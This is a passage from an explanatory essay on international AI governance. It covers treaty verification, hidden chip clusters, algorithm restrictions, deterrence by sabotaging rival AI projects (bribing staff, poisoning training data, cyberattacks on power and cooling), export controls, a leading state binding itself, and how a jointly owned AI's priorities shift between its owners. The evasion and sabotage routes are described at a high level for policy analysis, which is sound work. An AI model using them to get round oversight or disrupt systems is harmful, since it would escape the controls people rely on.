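| Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
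| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has tested a system on this scale. They also seem to contradict Scher and colleagues, who believed in 2025 that their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once. The difference is mostly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues want a system that even intelligence agencies could accept, while Scher and colleagues would let inspectors in and accept that some secrets might leak. Governments that are frightened enough might accept that risk, but Soviet leaders refused a similar bargain in 1946.

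### Hidden chips and better algorithms

An inspector has to show both that known data centres obey the rules and that there are no secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods and arranges them in six layers, so that one layer may catch what another misses. It warns that the system is only as strong as its weakest part. For example, even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a state can hide another.

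It might not have to hide many chips. Suppose each chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second, roughly what an H100 does at half its top speed. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's number. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 calculations today.

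| Hidden chips | With today's algorithms | With the algorithms of three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 hour |

Ten thousand chips are 0.05 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. Even if a count covered 99.95 per cent of the world's compute, the chips it missed could therefore complete a forbidden run in little more than a day. The limit leaves some margin, because a model trained right at the limit would be far behind today's best. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 10,000 chips almost four months, which gives spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it.

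Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on AI algorithms because otherwise the compute limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers. A single discovery can also bring sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. Their proposed treaty would use interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check on researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

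This is the treaty's most intrusive part and probably the hardest to verify, since a small team can test an idea on a few chips. Restricting compute might itself slow algorithmic progress if, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, many improvements work mainly at large scale. But AI systems that can do research would make verification harder, because they might find better algorithms on chips that are officially running existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control the use of models as well as their training. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so a treaty that controls only training may not remain an option for much longer.

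### Who would run the treaty

If a state breaks the treaty openly, inspections no longer help. The other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. They might have little time, since the chips would still exist and the violator could start using them at once. If the treaty instead required members to dismantle the chips and factories, a violator would need perhaps a decade to rebuild, but many harmless uses of AI would also end. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a political compromise.

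The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. The United States would give up its lead, and both would gain power over countries that had to accept rules they could not change. The council could admit other states with power or special leverage over AI development, but the draft keeps it small so that members can change the rules quickly.

Two rivals may restrain each other better than a single government would. But if they cooperated closely, they would have the inspectors, the chip records and the right to disrupt anyone else's project. Together they would be close to the dominant actor that Bostrom and pimpale describe. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the danger is greater without a treaty, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence.

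### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would keep a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. If every government knows this, none should try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

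A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then damage the project secretly, for example by bribing staff, corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself by moving a huge data centre underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

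They argue that this vulnerability already exists, but that governments must maintain it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Rivals would need to know which actions lead to which response. They would have to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, build data centres far from cities, and refrain from fortifying them. They would also need a way to tell an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. The threat of sabotage could help with this, because a state might accept inspections to avoid an attack.

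Each state added to a treaty must also agree to stop, but under MAIM a single rival with the means and the will to act can stop a project. If five rivals each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting and disabling it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. But if each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year is 23 per cent. More independent actors therefore make domination harder and accidental conflict more likely.

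### Detection, thresholds and escalation

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM requires a government to act before its rival succeeds, on whatever evidence it has. Nuclear deterrence centers instead on retaliation, which comes after an attack that nobody doubts has happened.

That evidence could easily mislead. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is a real attempt at superintelligence. If its spies detect a real attempt 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless project 10 per cent of the time, they will on average raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two thirds of the projects it sabotaged on their advice would be harmless. Satellites can easily spot buildings and power lines, but not a software breakthrough in an existing data centre. If developers can train large models across many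 small sites, as Harack and colleagues conservatively assume, spies will have more places to watch and saboteurs more to disable.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that companies are poorly protected against spies, and that inspections could supplement espionage. They suggest that AI systems might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. But this would need much the same technology as verifying a treaty, so MAIM cannot entirely avoid the problem of verification.

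It is also unclear when a state should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, but companies are automating research gradually. A rival that waits for 100 per cent automation may act too late, while one that sets its threshold at 26 per cent would already have reason to attack, because Anthropic has announced that level. A publicly agreed limit would help, but states would have to negotiate it, and until they do, the most nervous government able to attack sets the threshold for everyone.

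Sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better cyberweapons would make bombing unnecessary. They also note that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so victims might not notice some attacks. An unnoticed attack could avoid a crisis, but it weakens deterrence, because a government that blames bad luck for a disappointing run has no reason to abandon its project. To deter that government, a rival must reveal that it can sabotage the project, which gives the government a reason to retaliate and to repair the weaknesses it has discovered.

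*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would let a rival's lead become insurmountable. If so, governments can only choose how well to manage the standoff. This is a good argument for setting up hotlines and agreeing on limits, but it doesn't show that the standoff would be stable. A state may also leave a dangerous rival alone because the losses from an attack would be too great or its own people would oppose it, as the history of the American nuclear monopoly shows.

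### A lead held by allies

Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form a coalition to get ahead in AI. They would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them, until even their adversaries were better off accepting the same offer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly notes that cooperation with rivals may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead.

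The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added restrictions on equipment in 2023. Exporters need a licence to sell a controlled product, and the government can refuse to grant one or punish those who sell without one. The controls work best on products that few companies make. ASML's most advanced machines are large, rare and need regular service, so they are much harder to smuggle than chips.

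Despite smuggling, the controls seem to have limited China's compute much more than its AI capability, since Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months. Nobody knows how much shorter the gap would have been without the controls, because China would have bought more chips but might also have put less effort into efficiency and domestic production.

With a lead of seven months, the allies could stop for up to seven months before losing first place. Stronger controls might give them longer, and a rival that was falling behind might be more willing to accept a treaty. But controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which outsiders would find harder to monitor than sales by Nvidia and TSMC. A thief who copied a model could also erase much of the lead in a day.

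It is harder to make an offer that the weaker side can believe. If the allies promised to share power after winning, China would have to trust them to keep that promise when it could no longer resist. The same problem prevents bargains in the ruling-coalition model. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would sabotage an American project to monopolise superintelligence long before it lost the ability to resist. To bargain credibly, the allies would have to give something up while China could still hold them to the terms, for instance by supplying chips in return for inspections.

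The plan could also create the dominant power it is meant to prevent. About 72 per cent of recent AI compute is in the United States, so the country would outweigh its allies as well as China. The Netherlands and Taiwan could still restrain the United States while it needed their machines and chips, but not if it learned to make everything at home. A bloc of democracies is a better safeguard if its members keep separate control of things the others need.

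### A leader that binds itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries if it got far ahead in AI. They use "trampling" to mean a state's use of AI to threaten another country's survival. An adversary that expects to be trampled might start a war first, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. Private companies build the leading American systems, but that may not reassure foreign governments. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

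The United States can deter an adversary from preventive war without reassuring it completely. Suppose the adversary values its survival at 100 and would lose 20 in a preventive war. It should stay at peace as long as it thinks the risk of being destroyed is below 20 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, the same chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and the same chance that the United States would then destroy it. The total risk is 12.5 per cent. If the adversary became certain that AI can give a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the risk would rise to 50 per cent. The United States would then have to convince it that American leaders were much less aggressive than it had feared.

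A state can show that its promise of restraint is sincere by making a sacrifice, but most sacrifices prove little. If a peaceful America would sacrifice something worth 10 to avoid a war, so would an aggressive America that expected to gain 100 by dominating the world afterwards. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but it has to exceed what an aggressive leader would gain. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. A sincere president also cannot guarantee what the next one will do, and power may change the president who made the promise.

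Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps that might make a meaningful difference together. The United States could appoint officials known for restraint and have AI developers instruct their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the exceptions that let a president hide covert operations from most of its members. It would have to word such a law carefully. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as more than a week of combat by members of the armed forces, which could leave out a quick attack by AI systems. Special rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

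More speculatively, the United States could place many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To have less than half of recent compute on its own soil, the United States would have to put nearly a third of its chips abroad. This arrangement would be more convincing than a promise, but an AI-driven economy might soon make the loss of those chips seem small. The United States could also try to take them back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and its main target at the same time.

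The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that shut down important American assets if it strikes first. Other countries would need proof that these mechanisms worked and that there were no unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Enemies might fool the sensors, and an AI system that refused to attack anyone might still help design a successor that would. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

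If all of this worked, it would avert a preventive war, but it would not slow AI development or make an accident less likely, and one state would still be able to dominate. Other countries would be safe from that state only while its restraints held, though that might be long enough for some of them to catch up.

### What middle powers can withhold

Countries without leading AI companies still control things those companies need. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI chips, Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive material for printing circuits, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines. A supplier that no one can replace quickly can hold up production without a large coalition.

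Together, these countries could slow the United States and China at the same time. The world's AI compute has been roughly tripling each year. If new supply stopped and existing chips kept working, after one year the world would have about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years about a ninth. But the installed chips would still be enough for very large training runs, and algorithms would keep improving, so an embargo would be more useful for gaining time to reach a treaty than as a substitute for one.

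The suppliers would lose a lot of money, and each would hope that another would bear the cost. They are also vulnerable, because ASML depends on American components, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military support. A threat to stop deliveries might be more useful for getting a seat on the treaty's Executive Council, where the suppliers could keep the two largest powers from making all the rules. But each new member with a veto would make those rules harder to change when the technology changes.

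Countries that mainly buy AI have less leverage, but a group like the one Macron proposed could still run shared safety tests or refuse to buy from developers that reject inspections. A refusal to buy would hurt a developer more if its rivals had already accepted inspections.

### Whose interests a jointly owned AI would serve

States could also build advanced AI together. Pooling resources is among the easiest to verify of the agreements that Harack and colleagues study, because members can usually see how a joint institution uses their contributions. In the 1950s France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, even though these industries were vital in war. Members of a joint AI project would still need chip counts and inspections to check whether one of them was also running a secret project at home.

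They would also have to agree on what the AI should do. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that giving each owner's interests a fixed weight, such as half each, can be a bad bargain for owners who have different beliefs about the world.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one is worth 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second rule.

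Critch and Russell show that this happens generally. They look for policies that no alternative could improve for one owner without making another worse off, with each owner judging by its own beliefs. Under any such policy, the AI gives each owner this priority:

priority = starting weight × probability the owner's beliefs gave to what the AI has observed

The owners' relative priority stays fixed if they share beliefs, but if they disagree, it shifts towards the one whose predictions prove right. Suppose the United States and China start with equal weights and disagree about three safety tests. The United States gives each test an 80 per cent chance of failure, whatever happened in the others, and China gives it 20 per cent. If all three fail, American interests will count 64 times as much as Chinese ones.

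A joint project could therefore begin with equal partners and end up serving mostly one of them, without anyone breaking the agreement. How much the loser gives up depends on what the owners want. If a whole cake were worth only 22, Alice and Bob would expect 0.9 × 22 = 19.8 from the bet, and the best policy would be to split the cake whatever its colour. States that care far more about surviving than about gaining territory or wealth should likewise prefer an AI that protects both of them, even after one has been wrong many times.

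The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs, still disagree after discussing them, and leave the AI alone once they have built it. Real governments could exaggerate their confidence or try to influence the events they made predictions about. Critch and Russell hope that a better way to share an AI would make states less likely to race, but acknowledge that the owners must be willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled. A state that had lost most of its priority would have a strong reason to leave, and could start a rival project if it still had enough chips.
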